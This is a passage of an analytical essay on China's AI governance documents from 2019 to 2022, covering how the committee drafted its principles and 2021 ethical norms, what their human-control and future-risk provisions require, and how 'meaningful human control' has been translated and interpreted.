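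The idea was also easier to miss without its own heading. Journalists tend to report a list of principles by its headings, as Liu did, so "Long-term Planning" would have been listed if it had been a heading. Readers can't tell from the heading "Agile Governance" that the paragraph ends with a sentence on future AI.

As far as the record shows, no committee member has publicly explained these changes. The committee may have made them to save space, since it was fitting the principles into eight short paragraphs. The government was trying to build general AI, so a committee under one of its ministries might also have hesitated to list it as a hazard. Some members may also have found the subject too speculative, and one came close to saying so in public.

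### What committee members said that week

Zhang (2019) quoted three members in *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* the day after the release. Xue Lan, the chair, talked about how fast AI was changing the economy, government, national security and international relations, and about misinformation from deepfakes. The US Congress had held its first hearing on deepfakes the week before.

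Zeng also began with deepfakes, saying that many countries shared the concern and that the world needed "a global collaborative mechanism" for AI. By his count, some 40 countries and international organisations had published AI guidelines, and he wanted China to contribute its own experience. He said that many AI scientists and engineers have no training in judging the "long-term socioeconomic impacts" of what they make, by which he meant the effects of things they were already building. He proposed educating developers and the public.

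Li Renhan, the member from Shanghai University, made the only comment that touched on control. He said AI "is not as uncontrollable or mystical as some people think", and that rules should steer it in the right direction while leaving room for growth. This isn't what one would expect from someone who had pushed for a warning about superintelligence, but he didn't say which people he meant, and he may have been reassuring a public worried about robots in general.

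Zeng told CGTN that he expected to see "more concrete ways" of applying the principles in Beijing and Shanghai, which the science ministry had chosen as the first two pilot zones for AI innovation. He also discussed the principles on CGTN's talk show *The Point*, according to a notice from the Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences, which does not include what he said.

None of the published quotations mentions general AI, superintelligence or the last sentence of the principles. This is weak evidence about what the members believed, because reporters choose the quotations and the news that week was about fake videos, but it does show that nobody managed, or perhaps tried, to get future AI into the coverage. Zeng was much more direct later, in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview with a commentator from the party newspaper People's Daily, where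 he discussed the impact superintelligence could have and why safety should be the top priority.

### Did Zeng bring the sentence in?

Zeng is the obvious candidate for the source of the sentence on future AI. He had led the drafting of a text that also ended with a very similar sentence, and about three weeks later a committee he sat on published its own version. The other principles he surveyed didn't usually cover future AI, and he was already advising the Cambridge project on general AI.

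The Beijing text and the China Daily version both contain "continuous research", "potential risks" and "ensure that AI will always be beneficial". DigiChina's own translation also refers to continued research into potential risks and AI that always moves in a beneficial direction, so the shared structure must be in the Chinese as well. The Chinese wording may still be less similar than the English. If the same people prepared both the Beijing and China Daily English texts, they could have reused their own phrases even where the Chinese differed.

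Both texts also include avoiding monopolies over data and platforms, letting people revoke the use of their data, and applying principles over the whole life cycle of AI. None of these was among the five topics that Zeng had found everywhere. These overlaps suggest that wording passed between the two drafts or came from a common source, but they don't show which draft came first.

MERICS credits Zeng with "a leading role in drafting several seminal documents" among those it discusses, and it counts the 2019 principles as seminal. It doesn't say which documents he helped draft, but if it meant to include the principles, this would be the most direct claim about his role. Its endnote for the passage cites only the websites of his harmonious AI principles and his brain-inspired AI project, neither of which is an obvious source on how the committee worked.

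Huang Tiejun could just as easily have brought the sentence over from the Beijing text. He was the committee member from Peking University and also a leader of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which issued that text. He took the dangers of general AI seriously, too. In 2021 Liu Yuqing, Zhang Yuhuai and five colleagues, including Huang, published a Chinese article on the subject, *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They warned that humans may face major safety risks once general AI arrives, and traced these to models that nobody can explain, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an autonomous consciousness that nobody can control. They proposed, among other measures, assessing such a system's abilities, motives and behaviour, and strictly limiting its basic values.

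This is far more explicit than anything in the 2019 principles, but it came two years later. Zeng's connection to the subject is documented from before June 2019, which is the main reason to rank him ahead of Huang. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Xue joined Bengio, Hinton and colleagues in warning of an irreversible loss of human control over AI, but his view in 2024 is likewise weak evidence of what he wanted in 2019.

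Xi's 2018 speech explains part of the wording. The committee repeated his phrase "potential risks" and, in its preamble, his three adjectives for AI: secure, reliable and controllable. A committee under a ministry would have wanted to echo him whoever its members were. But Xi hadn't distinguished future AI from present AI, and the clause reaches step (c) because it does. Perhaps someone found it safer to attach the idea to his phrase, since it would have looked odd alone. Gao Wen, who also co-wrote the 2021 article, had lectured the Politburo at the session where Xi spoke, so more advanced AI may have come up there, although the published account doesn't mention it.

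Foreign texts had raised the issue earlier. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which came out of a conference in California and are available in Chinese, include a principle on "catastrophic or existential risks" that calls for planning and mitigation in proportion to their expected impact (quoted in Conn, 2017, *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*). The committee could have taken the topic from there, but its wording is much closer to the Beijing text. Even if the idea came from abroad, it may have reached the committee through Zeng, who collected foreign principles and was the member most likely to know them well.

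That leaves the ministry's staff and the people who answered the call for suggestions. Xue told CGTN that "the government put tremendous attention to regulation and wrote these principles". He may have been speaking loosely to foreign viewers. If he meant it literally, officials did much of the drafting, and one of them could have copied a sentence from the Beijing text, which was public and came from an institute that the ministry supported.

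The clause probably came from the Beijing text or the group that worked on it. Zeng is the person most likely to have brought it to the committee, though this is much less certain. It is even less clear who removed the mention of general AI and superintelligence. Li may have objected, given his remark, and the ministry had a motive. Zeng himself may also have offered the milder wording because he thought the others would accept nothing stronger.

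## How the 2021 ethical norms were drafted and what they require

The governance committee issued the norms on 25 September 2021 at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing, 27 months after its previous document, the 2019 principles. In the preamble, the committee described the norms as a way to refine those principles and put them into practice. The State Council had wanted initial ethical norms in some areas by 2020, so the committee was most of a year late unless the 2019 principles count.

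Xue Lan, the chair, said in an interview on Tsinghua University's website that the committee chose the forum for publicity. He said that if people ignore the small problems of a new technology, these can build up until the whole of society opposes it and it can't develop further. He thought the norms would give companies a clear standard and government departments a useful guide. He was defending ethics as a way to protect the industry, an argument that doesn't depend on AI becoming much more capable.

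### What is known about the drafting

The ministry's notice lists three stages: research on particular topics (专题调研), concentrated drafting (集中起草) and consultation (意见征询). It doesn't date the stages or identify the people the committee consulted. For the 2019 principles, the committee had at least mentioned an online call for suggestions. No draft of the norms seems to be public.

According to the notice, the drafters fully considered public concerns about privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness. All four are present harms, step (a) on the scale for reading these documents. The Chinese text also lists the contents of the norms, including the general rules and the arrangements for implementation. The English translation in CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) instead suggests that the public's concerns "extended to" these sections, as though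 people had commented on a draft chapter by chapter.

No public source lists the people who wrote the norms. The ministry credited the committee as a whole, and so did the South China Morning Post's report *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time*. Only the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, Zeng Yi's centre at the Institute of Automation, seems to have named anyone. Its web page *Ethical Principles, Norms and Specifications*, which presents texts that its scientists worked on, credits Zeng as "one of the authors".

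This is a self-description, though a fairly restrained one. On the same page, the centre calls Zeng the "lead author" of the Beijing AI Principles and "one of the main authors" of the 2019 principles, so it claims a slightly smaller role for him in the 2021 norms. It credits his colleague Enmeng Lu with taking part in the Beijing text but lists nobody except Zeng for either national document. The Carnegie Council calls Zeng a main drafter of the 2019 principles in its biography of him, which doesn't mention the norms. The biography may simply predate September 2021, since the work it features is a podcast from April of that year.

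Neither Zeng nor any other committee member seems to have described the drafting in public. Xue's remarks at the forum were about the norms' purpose. *China responsible on AI ethical governance* (Zeng, November 2022) includes the norms among China's "national guidelines" on AI ethics. Zeng signed the article as a committee member but didn't discuss how the committee wrote them. He was quick to promote them abroad, and his centre had an English translation online by 27 September 2021, two days after their release.

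Others at Zeng's institute were also working on AI ethics in these months. Zhang Zhaoxiang, Zhang Jiyu and Tan Tieniu (2021), two of whom worked there, published a review of the field in an academy journal, with funding from the academy's ethics research programme. They recommended combining education, ethical norms, technical tools, law and international cooperation. Nothing connects their article with the committee's drafting.

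### Zeng's other ethics posts

Zeng collected several other posts while the committee was working on the norms. BrainCog, his project's website, gives the dates:

- from 2019, expert in the World Health Organization's group on AI ethics in health;
- from 2020, expert in the group that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, set up to draft a global text on AI ethics;
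- from 2020, board member of the AI committee under China's national science and technology ethics committee;
- from 2021, chair of the committee on information technology and AI under the academy's own ethics committee.

An outside biography, Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*, confirms the two international posts and a seat on an AI ethics sub-committee. BrainCog is the only source for the academy post, which it lists twice under slightly different names. It also lists Zeng as a consultant to China's national commission for UNESCO from 2020 and as deputy chair of an industry alliance's AI governance committee from 2021.

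These posts gave Zeng an unusual view of other people's AI principles. In his slides for a November 2020 forum, *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, Zeng (2020) counted at least 76 sets of principles worldwide. He arranged the ideas behind them on a scale from human-centred to ecology-centred, and seems to have put the governance committee's work under "AI for Sustainable Development", beside the Beijing AI Principles.

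His own writing in these years was mostly about existing technology, including papers on facial recognition, a set of principles on AI for children and a declaration on brain-computer interfaces. He also co-wrote a 2020 paper on catastrophic risks that covered the long-term safety of general AI. Little of this is recognisable in the norms. For example, the committee asked for help for "vulnerable groups" but didn't mention children.

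The first basic requirement of the norms reads like a compromise between Zeng's vocabulary and someone else's. In 2019 Zeng had contrasted harmony with the "human-centric" approach of many companies. The committee began the requirement with "people-centred" (以人为本), a stock phrase of Chinese officials, but also called for harmony between humans and machines and for ecological sustainability.

### Similarities with UNESCO's Recommendation

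UNESCO's group had 24 experts, and their draft was open for public comment by July 2020, according to Enterprise AI's *AI Ethics Panel Solicits Public Comments* (2020). UNESCO's member states adopted the final Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, two months after the Chinese norms came out, so the committee can't have worked from the adopted version. But Zeng had known the draft for more than a year.

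Both texts apply ethics to the whole life cycle of an AI system and treat public understanding of AI ethics as a principle in its own right. Public understanding was not one of the usual topics in Zeng's 2019 comparison. UNESCO's members agreed that an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility, and the Chinese committee similarly wrote that humans are the party ultimately responsible (人类是最终责任主体).

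The wording on rights also moved closer to UNESCO's. In 2019 the committee avoided the standard Chinese term for human rights, 人权, but in 2021 it used the term in the first basic requirement. Elsewhere in the 2021 norms, it told officials to protect people's freedom and dignity. It also told everyone to follow "national or regional" ethics, which leaves a government plenty of room to interpret those rights.

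None of this proves that the committee borrowed from UNESCO. The committee had already used the life-cycle idea in 2019, before UNESCO's group existed, and by 2020 it could have borrowed from 76 other texts. Zeng later wrote that the values in a Chinese government position paper of November 2022 were consistent with UNESCO's. Yang judges that the committee's norms and a later party and government document on science ethics already contained most of that paper. But Zeng was assessing the position paper rather than the norms, and he had helped write the UNESCO text.

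The two texts also differ in large ways. UNESCO's is mostly addressed to governments and has chapters on policy areas such as education and health, whereas the Chinese committee arranged its requirements by the role people play in AI. UNESCO's members agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, but the norms contain no such statement.

### Twenty-five articles

The norms have 25 articles in six chapters. Articles 1 to 4 are general, Articles 5 to 22 contain one specific requirement each, and the last three deal with implementation. The six basic requirements, all in Article 3, apply to everyone:

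1. Improve human well-being, and put the public interest first.
2. Promote fairness. Help vulnerable groups, and offer them alternatives where necessary.
3. Protect privacy and data security, including people's rights to know about and consent to the use of their information.
4. Keep AI controllable and trustworthy.
5. Take responsibility. Set up ways to hold people accountable, and don't dodge investigations.
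6. Improve people's knowledge of AI ethics.

The 18 specific requirements depend on what a person or organisation is doing.

| Role | Activities | Specific requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Management (Articles 5–9) | Planning, making policy and standards, allocating resources, supervision | Agile governance; setting an example; proper use of power; risk prevention; openness |
| Research and development (10–13) | Scientific research, developing technology and products | Self-discipline; data quality; safety and transparency; avoiding bias |
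| Supply (14–17) | Production, operation, sales | Market rules; quality control; users' rights; emergency plans |
| Use (18–22) | Buying, consuming and operating products | Good use; no misuse; no illegal use; feedback; skills |

This clearly improves on the 2019 principles, in which the committee often did not say who should act. Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at MERICS, made a similar point when she told the South China Morning Post that the norms were the Chinese government's first "specification" on AI ethics after a period of "high-level principles".

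### A hospital buys a diagnostic system

Suppose a hospital in a provincial city wants to buy software that looks for lung tumours on chest scans. The regional health authority, which decides whether to pay for it, counts as a manager under the norms. Article 5 requires managers to be realistic and not chase quick results, so an order for every hospital to install the software by December would be hard to justify. Under Article 7, the authority must respect patients' privacy and dignity and must not abuse its powers, so it could hardly demand the scans for an unrelated purpose. Under Article 8, it should also watch for risks.

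The chapter on research and development applies to the company's engineers. Under Article 11, their data should be complete, accurate, consistent and up to date. Under Article 12, they should make the software explainable and reliable. Under Article 13, they should check for bias. For example, if all their scans came from new machines in Shanghai, the software might do badly on images from an older machine in a county clinic. Article 13 also calls for stronger ethics review during data collection and algorithm development, but doesn't specify who should carry it out. The 2023 trial measures on ethics review later made hospitals and companies responsible for reviewing certain projects.

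When the company sells the product, it takes on a supplier's duties. Article 14 forbids it to use a data monopoly to disrupt competition, which could matter if it wanted exclusive rights to the hospital's scans. Article 15 forbids it to sell a product that fails quality standards. A patient would most notice Article 16, which requires suppliers to tell users that a product or service contains AI, state what it can and can't do, and give them a simple way to opt out. Article 17 also requires emergency plans and compensation for losses.

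The hospital and its doctors are users. They should evaluate the software before adopting it (Article 18) and learn its limits (Article 19). If the company developed it only for adults, a doctor who runs it on a child's scan is probably misusing it. Doctors should report security flaws, and even gaps in the law, to the relevant parties and help fix them (Article 21). They should learn to operate the software and to cope when it fails (Article 22).

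The norms are less clear about who has to tell the patient. The hospital is a user, because buying and operating a product count as use, but it also looks like a supplier, because it provides a service to patients. If it is only a user, the duty in Article 16 falls on a software company that never meets the patient, and the company could satisfy that duty by telling the hospital. The committee defined the roles by activity, so the sensible reading is that an organisation can have two roles at once. A cautious hospital would tell its patients anyway and let those who object have a doctor read the scan instead.

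The norms are least helpful when something goes wrong. If software misses a tumour and the doctor trusts it, the machine can't be blamed, because the committee made humans ultimately responsible. The committee also asked everyone to clarify their responsibilities. But it didn't divide the blame among the engineer, the company, the hospital and the doctor, or give the patient anywhere to complain, so the patient would have to rely on ordinary law.

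### In force, without penalties

Under Article 25, the norms took effect on the day the committee published them, so it is odd that AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* labels them "proposed" and "not yet enacted". In contrast, Digital Policy Alert's *New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Ethics Code adopted* dates their adoption to 25 September 2021, and the OECD's entry, *Ethical Norms for New Generation AI*, lists them as active and non-binding.

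The OECD's description is the best of these. AGORA's label is probably a mistake. AGORA may have avoided "enacted" because it is a poor word for guidance from an expert committee, but it lists the same committee's 2019 principles as enacted. The entry's summary was still awaiting a second editor's check, and there is no sign that the committee was working on a final version. The ministry's website carried the same text in December 2024.

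AGORA also describes the norms as applying mainly to the private sector rather than the government. But on paper, the norms have more requirements for officials than for engineers. Five of the 18 specific requirements are for management, which the committee defined to include making policy and supervising others.

The language is also firmer than it was in 2019. The committee only "opposed" the theft of personal information in 2019, but in 2021 it wrote that people "must not" (不得) do it. Article 20 "strictly forbids" (严禁) endangering national security. The norms have no article on inspections or fines, and Article 23 only has the committee interpret the norms and guide their implementation. They are still easy to mistake for a regulation because of the firmer language and because they have articles on their scope, their starting date and who interprets them.

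Some of the duties in the norms are binding because they also appear in a law. China's legislature passed the Personal Information Protection Law in August 2021, a month before the norms came out, and Article 3 of the norms repeats its requirement that personal information be handled lawfully, properly, only as necessary and in good faith. A hospital that mishandles scans can therefore face penalties under the law. If it buys diagnostic software without evaluating it first, it violates Article 18 of the norms, but that alone carries no penalty.

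Critics have focused on enforcement. CSET pointed out that the committee specified neither how the norms would be enforced nor any punishment for violating them. The OECD's entry says this in nearly the same words, so it isn't really an independent criticism. A writer for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute found it "mystifying" that China should publish an ethics code at all, given its use of facial recognition to track Uighurs. Article 7 does prohibit officials from abusing their power over AI to violate people's rights, but the committee had no means of enforcing this against the police.

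Arcesati saw the norms as part of a "heavy-handed model" and a clear message to technology companies whose business depends on recommendation algorithms. The timing supports her view, since the government was restraining large technology companies that year. But most of the pressure came from the internet regulator, whose binding rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022. Companies faced much less risk in disregarding the committee than in disregarding the regulator.

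The best reply to the critics is that the committee never meant the norms to be sufficient on their own. Under Article 24, government departments, companies, universities, research institutes and associations may use them to write more specific norms and measures. This makes sense for a text that covers both tumour detection and facial recognition, because the right checks for one would be useless for the other. Departments with legal powers could also add the penalties that the committee couldn't. A few months earlier, Liu Lu, Yang Xiaolei and Gao Wen (2021) had recommended a similar system of supervision, which would combine ethics, law and policy and expand in stages as the technology developed.

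However, Article 24 says "may" (可), so an organisation that writes no rules of its own still complies. Companies that do write rules can choose how demanding to make them. Yin Qi, the committee member from the facial-recognition company Megvii, told a conference in July 2020 that a year earlier his company had become the first AI firm in China to set up a governance committee. According to Xinmin Weekly (2020), he compared unresolved legal and ethical conflicts to time bombs that could destroy a business. This motive for self-regulation is strongest where a company expects a scandal or a lawsuit.

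## Human control and future risk in the 2021 norms

The governance committee ended its 2019 principles with a call for continued research into the potential risks of more advanced future AI (the future-risk clause). No article of the 2021 norms repeats it, even though the norms are more than twice as long as the principles. The norms do add a requirement that AI must always stay under human control. How much concern about future AI remains in the norms depends mostly on what that requirement means.

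### Five provisions on control and risk

Five provisions deal with control or risk in general. The last column gives their grades on the four-step scale, from present harms (a) to named dangers such as superintelligence (d).

| Provision | Addressed to | What it asks for | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 3(4) | Everyone | Let people refuse AI services, leave an interaction or halt a system at any time; keep AI always under human control | (a) for the rights, (b) for control |
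| Article 3(6) | Everyone | Neither underestimate nor exaggerate ethical risks | (b) |
| Article 8 | Managers | Study potential risks, monitor and assess them, set up early warning | (b) |
| Article 12 | Researchers and developers | Make systems more controllable and, gradually, verifiable and predictable | (a) |
| Article 17 | Suppliers | Plan for emergencies, guard against systemic failures, help others intervene | (a) |

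Article 3(4) is the hardest to grade. The rights to refuse AI or to stop dealing with it are consumer rights, which would help someone using an automated phone line, for example, and versions of them recur in Articles 16 and 19. Keeping AI always under human control is a bigger demand. One could argue for step (d), because a duty to stay in control makes little sense unless control could be lost. But the committee didn't name loss of control as a danger, and the duty covers a spam filter as much as a superintelligence, so (b) seems fairer. The duty is still stronger than the usual requirement that AI be "controllable", which a system can meet while nobody is controlling it.

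People on either side of an argument about advanced AI could cite Article 3(6). A committee member who thought superintelligence was science fiction could use it to accuse those worried about it of exaggerating the risk, and they could use it to accuse him of underestimating the risk. The committee did not say which mistake was more common.

Under Article 8, managers should adopt "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维), a stock official phrase for preparing for the worst case. No other article comes as close to discussing catastrophe, though officials also use the phrase about the economy. Since management includes planning and allocating resources, the head of a laboratory might count as a manager, but an engineer training a new model wouldn't. The articles on research and development don't mention potential risks.

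Much of Article 12 comes from the fifth of the 2019 principles, on safety and controllability. The committee added that AI should be understandable, verifiable, predictable and adaptable. Adaptability may conflict with predictability, since a system that adjusts itself to new conditions is harder to predict. In 2019 the committee also called for the capacity to assess and control AI safety. The nearest equivalent in 2021 is in Article 8, which makes managers responsible for dealing with "ethical risks".

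Under Article 17, suppliers of products in service should be ready at any time to help "relevant parties" (相关主体) intervene lawfully in a system. The committee didn't define these parties, but regulators and customers are the obvious candidates.

### What is missing from the Chinese

The committee's Chinese text doesn't contain the terms for "future" (未来), "more advanced" (更高级), "general AI" (通用人工智能), "superintelligence" (超级智能) or "loss of control" (失控). The English translation from Zeng Yi's centre at the Institute of Automation uses "future" only in the slogan "human community with a shared future", where the Chinese word means "destiny".

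The committee probably left out the future-risk clause deliberately. In 2019 the clause ended the principle on agile governance. Article 5 of the norms covers the same subject and opens with the same phrase about respecting the laws of AI's development, so whoever wrote it seems to have had the 2019 paragraph at hand. But Article 5 ends with a call for orderly, healthy and sustainable development instead.

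Article 8 keeps part of the 2019 clause. In the 2019 Chinese text, the committee wanted people to research and anticipate (研究和预判) the potential risks of "future, more advanced AI". In 2021 it wanted managers to study and assess (研判) the potential risks of "AI development". The new wording is very close to Xi Jinping's 2018 call for analysing and preventing potential risks in the development of AI, and the article's heading also uses his word "prevention". The committee therefore kept the part of the clause that came from Xi and dropped the reference to more advanced AI, which went beyond his remark.

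"Potential" (潜在) does not necessarily refer to the distant future. Xue Lan used the same Chinese word when he warned about the small problems of new technologies.

Article 25, under which the committee will revise the norms as AI develops, is the only provision that clearly addresses future changes in AI. It would have allowed the committee to restore the clause later, but didn't commit the committee to studying anything in the meantime.

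### "Meaningful" and "suspend"

English readers may understand Article 3(4) differently depending on the translation they use. *The Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence, China*, the translation from Zeng's centre, differs from CSET's in two places that matter here. AGORA reproduces the centre's translation, so that wording has reached people who never visit the centre's website.

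| Chinese | Zeng's centre | CSET |
|---|---|---|
| 中止 (what people may do to a running system) | suspend | terminate |
| 人类控制 (what AI must always be under) | meaningful human control | human control |

The centre's translation is closer on the first point. 中止 means stopping something partway, perhaps to resume it later, while 终止, which sounds identical, means ending it for good. CSET therefore gave people a somewhat stronger right than the committee had. The practical difference may be small, because nothing in the norms obliges anyone to restart a system. A bigger problem is that the committee gave the right to "humans" (人类) without saying which ones. A passenger presumably can't halt a city's traffic-control system, but the norms don't specify who can.

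CSET is right on the second point. The Chinese text has no modifier before "human control", and the drafters could have added 有意义的 ("meaningful") if they had wanted one.

The word matters because "meaningful human control" is a term from the debate over autonomous weapons. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credits the British campaign group Article 36 with coining it, and the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* traces it to a 2013 policy paper on Britain's approach to unmanned systems. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an April 2016 briefing for diplomats, Roff and Moyes explained the adjective by arguing that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, isn't in control in any substantive sense. Human Rights Watch (2018)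 told a UN meeting that some states add a word such as "meaningful" or "effective" to stress that control shouldn't be illusory.

Philosophers have since tried to define the term. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) sets out two widely used conditions, tracking and tracing. A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour would change when the relevant people's reasons changed. A self-driving car that brakes and merges perfectly would still fail this condition if it drove for speed when its owner cared more about arriving safely. The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

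Still, the word "meaningful" has never had an agreed definition. *Meaningful human control* (2021), a paper on turning the idea into design requirements, notes that people who agree on the need for human control often disagree about what makes it meaningful. Roff and Moyes admitted that the word mainly signals a need for further definition, and they often used plain "human control" as a synonym. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that by 2025 support was growing for a different phrase, "context-appropriate human control and judgment".

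This gives the centre a partial defence. If specialists treat the two phrases as interchangeable, adding "meaningful" may only make the reference clear to foreigners. Chinese scholars do the reverse and leave the word out. *致命性自主武器全球治理中“人类控制”的联盟政治* (Zhu Rongsheng, Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Su Shi, 2023), a report on the diplomacy of autonomous weapons, uses 人类控制, the words in Article 3(4), for the subject of the dispute.

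The rest of the norms also cover much of what Roff and Moyes wanted, without using the foreign term. Roff and Moyes listed predictable, reliable and transparent technology, which the committee asked for in Article 12. They also listed accurate information for the user, and in Article 16 the committee asked for information about a product's functions and limits. Their other two elements were a chance to intervene in time, which is covered in Articles 3(4) and 17, and accountability, which is covered in Article 3(5).

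But the plain phrase can also mean much less. Chinese diplomats insist that autonomous weapons stay "always under human control", and Mako (2026), in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, argues that this leaves considerable room for autonomy. He thinks that in practice it is closer to supervising a weapon than to approving every targeting decision. A 2022 Chinese proposal would ban only weapons that met all five of its criteria, one of which is that nobody could terminate the weapon. A weapon that its operators could switch off would therefore escape the ban, however little they understood it. China's 2025 submission to the United Nations on military AI again puts people in control of weapons and makes them ultimately responsible for them, but does not use the word "meaningful".

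These statements concern weapons and come from another part of the government, so they don't settle what the committee meant in a civilian text. But they show that "meaningful" narrows a phrase that the Chinese state has preferred to keep broad. The centre's version is best read as an interpretation, and probably a sincere one. In a July 2023 briefing to the UN Security Council, published as *AI for the good of international peace and security* (Zeng, 2023), Zeng said that human control of weapons must be "sufficient, effective and responsible", and that people shouldn't be so overloaded with information that they can't exercise it. He also warned that AI could cause human extinction, and that nobody had given superintelligence a practical reason to protect people. The 2021 norms, which he helped write, contain no such warnings.

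### Was the concern diluted?

The missing clause may mean that the committee weakened its concern about the far future. It had reached step (c) in 2019, but in 2021 it went no higher than (b), despite having far more room. It replaced a paragraph's ending about future AI with a blander one, and replaced its own wording on risk with wording much closer to Xi's.

A more charitable explanation is that the committee turned the concern into a general duty of control and relied on the 2019 principles for the rest. According to the preamble, the norms build on those principles, and no article repeals any of them. The wording is also weak evidence for this explanation. The committee used the phrase "ensure that AI always" (确保人工智能始终) once in each document. In 2019 the phrase introduced the goal of AI developing in a direction that benefits humanity, and in 2021 the goal of AI staying under human control.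 Perhaps somebody rewrote the old sentence around a goal that people could check, since an engineer can test whether a stop command works but not whether AI will always be beneficial.

The clue is weak, because official Chinese sentences are ordinarily written this way. There is also little evidence that the control duty came from worry about advanced AI. When the ministry announced the norms, the public concerns it cited were all about present harms. The rights listed in the same sentence as the duty would suit someone unhappy with an app. The preamble retains the 2019 principles, but this achieves little because they carry no penalties. A civil servant who works only from the norms will find nothing in them that calls for studying more advanced AI.

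But the committee left out other aims besides the future-risk clause, including narrowing the gaps between regions and closing the digital divide, and this doesn't suggest that Chinese officials had stopped caring about poor provinces. The norms are mostly rules of conduct for people who handle AI, so some broad policy goals were bound to be left out. That explains the absence of the future-risk clause less well, because the clause would have fitted easily into Article 8.

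Future risk doesn't seem to have become a forbidden subject, either. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs expressed concern about the "long-term impacts and potential risks" of military AI in its December 2021 *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications*. The paper is about military uses of AI, and long-term risks aren't necessarily risks from more capable machines, but it suggests that an official text could still discuss risks beyond the next few years.

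"Dilution" better describes what happened to the research task, because the detailed rules no longer mention studying more advanced AI and nothing equivalent replaced it. The charitable account is right that control became much more prominent, moving from one desirable quality of AI systems to a basic requirement for everyone. Neither change proves that the committee wanted to play down future AI, and any explanation of its motive is a guess without a draft or a member's account.

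### A research system that works by itself

Suppose a company in Hefei builds an AI system to find better battery materials. The system reads papers, plans experiments, runs them with robots day and night, orders chemicals and rewrites parts of its own planning software. It makes several hundred small decisions an hour, and two employees watch over it.

Under the 2019 principles, a company should keep making an AI system more transparent, reliable and controllable, and learn to assess its safety. It should decide who is accountable, warn people about possible risks and deal with problems promptly. The principles don't require that anyone be able to stop the system.

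Under the 2021 norms, someone must be able to stop the laboratory's AI system at any time. Stopping it has to halt the robots, the chemical orders and the software. Because the system edits its own code, a careful company would keep the stop mechanism somewhere the system can't alter. Article 12 points towards keeping complete records of what the system did and why, and Article 10 towards reviewing whether the research is ethical. If a robot mixes something explosive, the company can't shift responsibility to the machine. If the company sells the system to other laboratories, it also takes on a supplier's duties.

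It is less obvious how two people can keep the system "always" under control. If they approve every decision, there is no point in having an autonomous system. If they only look at weekly summaries, they may notice a dangerous pattern too late. Baum and colleagues argue that this problem is built into such systems, and that people should exercise much of their control before the system starts work. Under their approach, the company would set rules and limits in advance and specify when the system must stop and ask. Afterwards, the company would inspect the records and improve the rules. In Hefei this could mean a list of forbidden compounds, a ban on unapproved changes to the planning software, and an automatic pause whenever an experiment gets too hot.

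The Chinese wording doesn't clearly require any of this. Two tired employees with a working stop command would satisfy a loose reading of "human control". The centre's word "meaningful" would also require them to understand the system well enough to know when to use the command.

Suppose the company plans a successor that could design new AI systems as well as batteries. The future-risk clause was about this sort of case. Somebody should study the dangers before such a system exists, but the clause doesn't make that the company's job. Article 8 of the norms might apply to the company's directors, but they could satisfy it by monitoring the present system for fires. Neither document requires the company to wait or to run particular tests before it starts building.

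Article 3(4) could still stop the project if the company took it literally, because a company that must always keep AI under human control shouldn't run a system it may be unable to control. But to find out whether it could control the successor, the company would have to study its risks in advance, and the norms don't call for its engineers to do that.

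## From voluntary norms to compulsory review and warnings of lost control, 2022 to 2026

The 2021 norms left open who should carry out ethics reviews of AI. The Communist Party and the government settled this over the next four and a half years, and an organisation whose AI research carries ethical risks must now have it approved by a review committee. In the same years, Chinese regulators and their technical advisers began to write openly about people losing control of AI. They did so in separate, voluntary documents, and the compulsory reviews deal mostly with harms that already exist.

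### An order from the top

The duty to hold reviews came from much higher up than the governance committee. In March 2022 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued their *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2022). "Opinions" of this kind are instructions to lower levels of government. They cover all of science, including medicine and animal experiments. The two offices told organisations working on AI to set up ethics committees, and told ministries to write review procedures and punish violations. Possible punishments include stopping a project, taking back its funding and temporarily barring the people responsible from government-funded research.

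The science ministry published a draft of the opinions in July 2021, according to a translator's note at CSET, two months before the governance committee issued its norms, so the opinions don't appear to have begun as a follow-up to them. The final opinions don't refer to the norms. They call on officials to formulate ethics norms for AI, even though the committee had published its own six months earlier, and to turn important ethics norms into laws and regulations by 2025.

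The opinions are at step (b) of the four-step scale, which covers unspecified potential risks. The two offices wanted "forward-looking research" on ethical issues and early warning of risks from new technologies, but they didn't mention AI more capable than today's.

The opinions put the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission in charge of guiding the new system. Zeng Yi, who had been on the commission's AI committee since 2020, publicly supported them two days after their release in a China Science Daily article, translated as *Deep Coordination among Development, Ethics, and Governance of Science and Technology* (2022), which he signed as a member of the governance committee. He complained that AI research had no clear system of ethics review, and urged AI institutions to set up committees for high-risk applications as soon as possible. He thought it "debatable" whether low-risk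 AI research needed a full review, and suggested that researchers might only have to file a record of it. His main example of an unsolved problem was users' right to know and choose what happens to their personal data, and he didn't mention future AI.

### Review becomes a procedure

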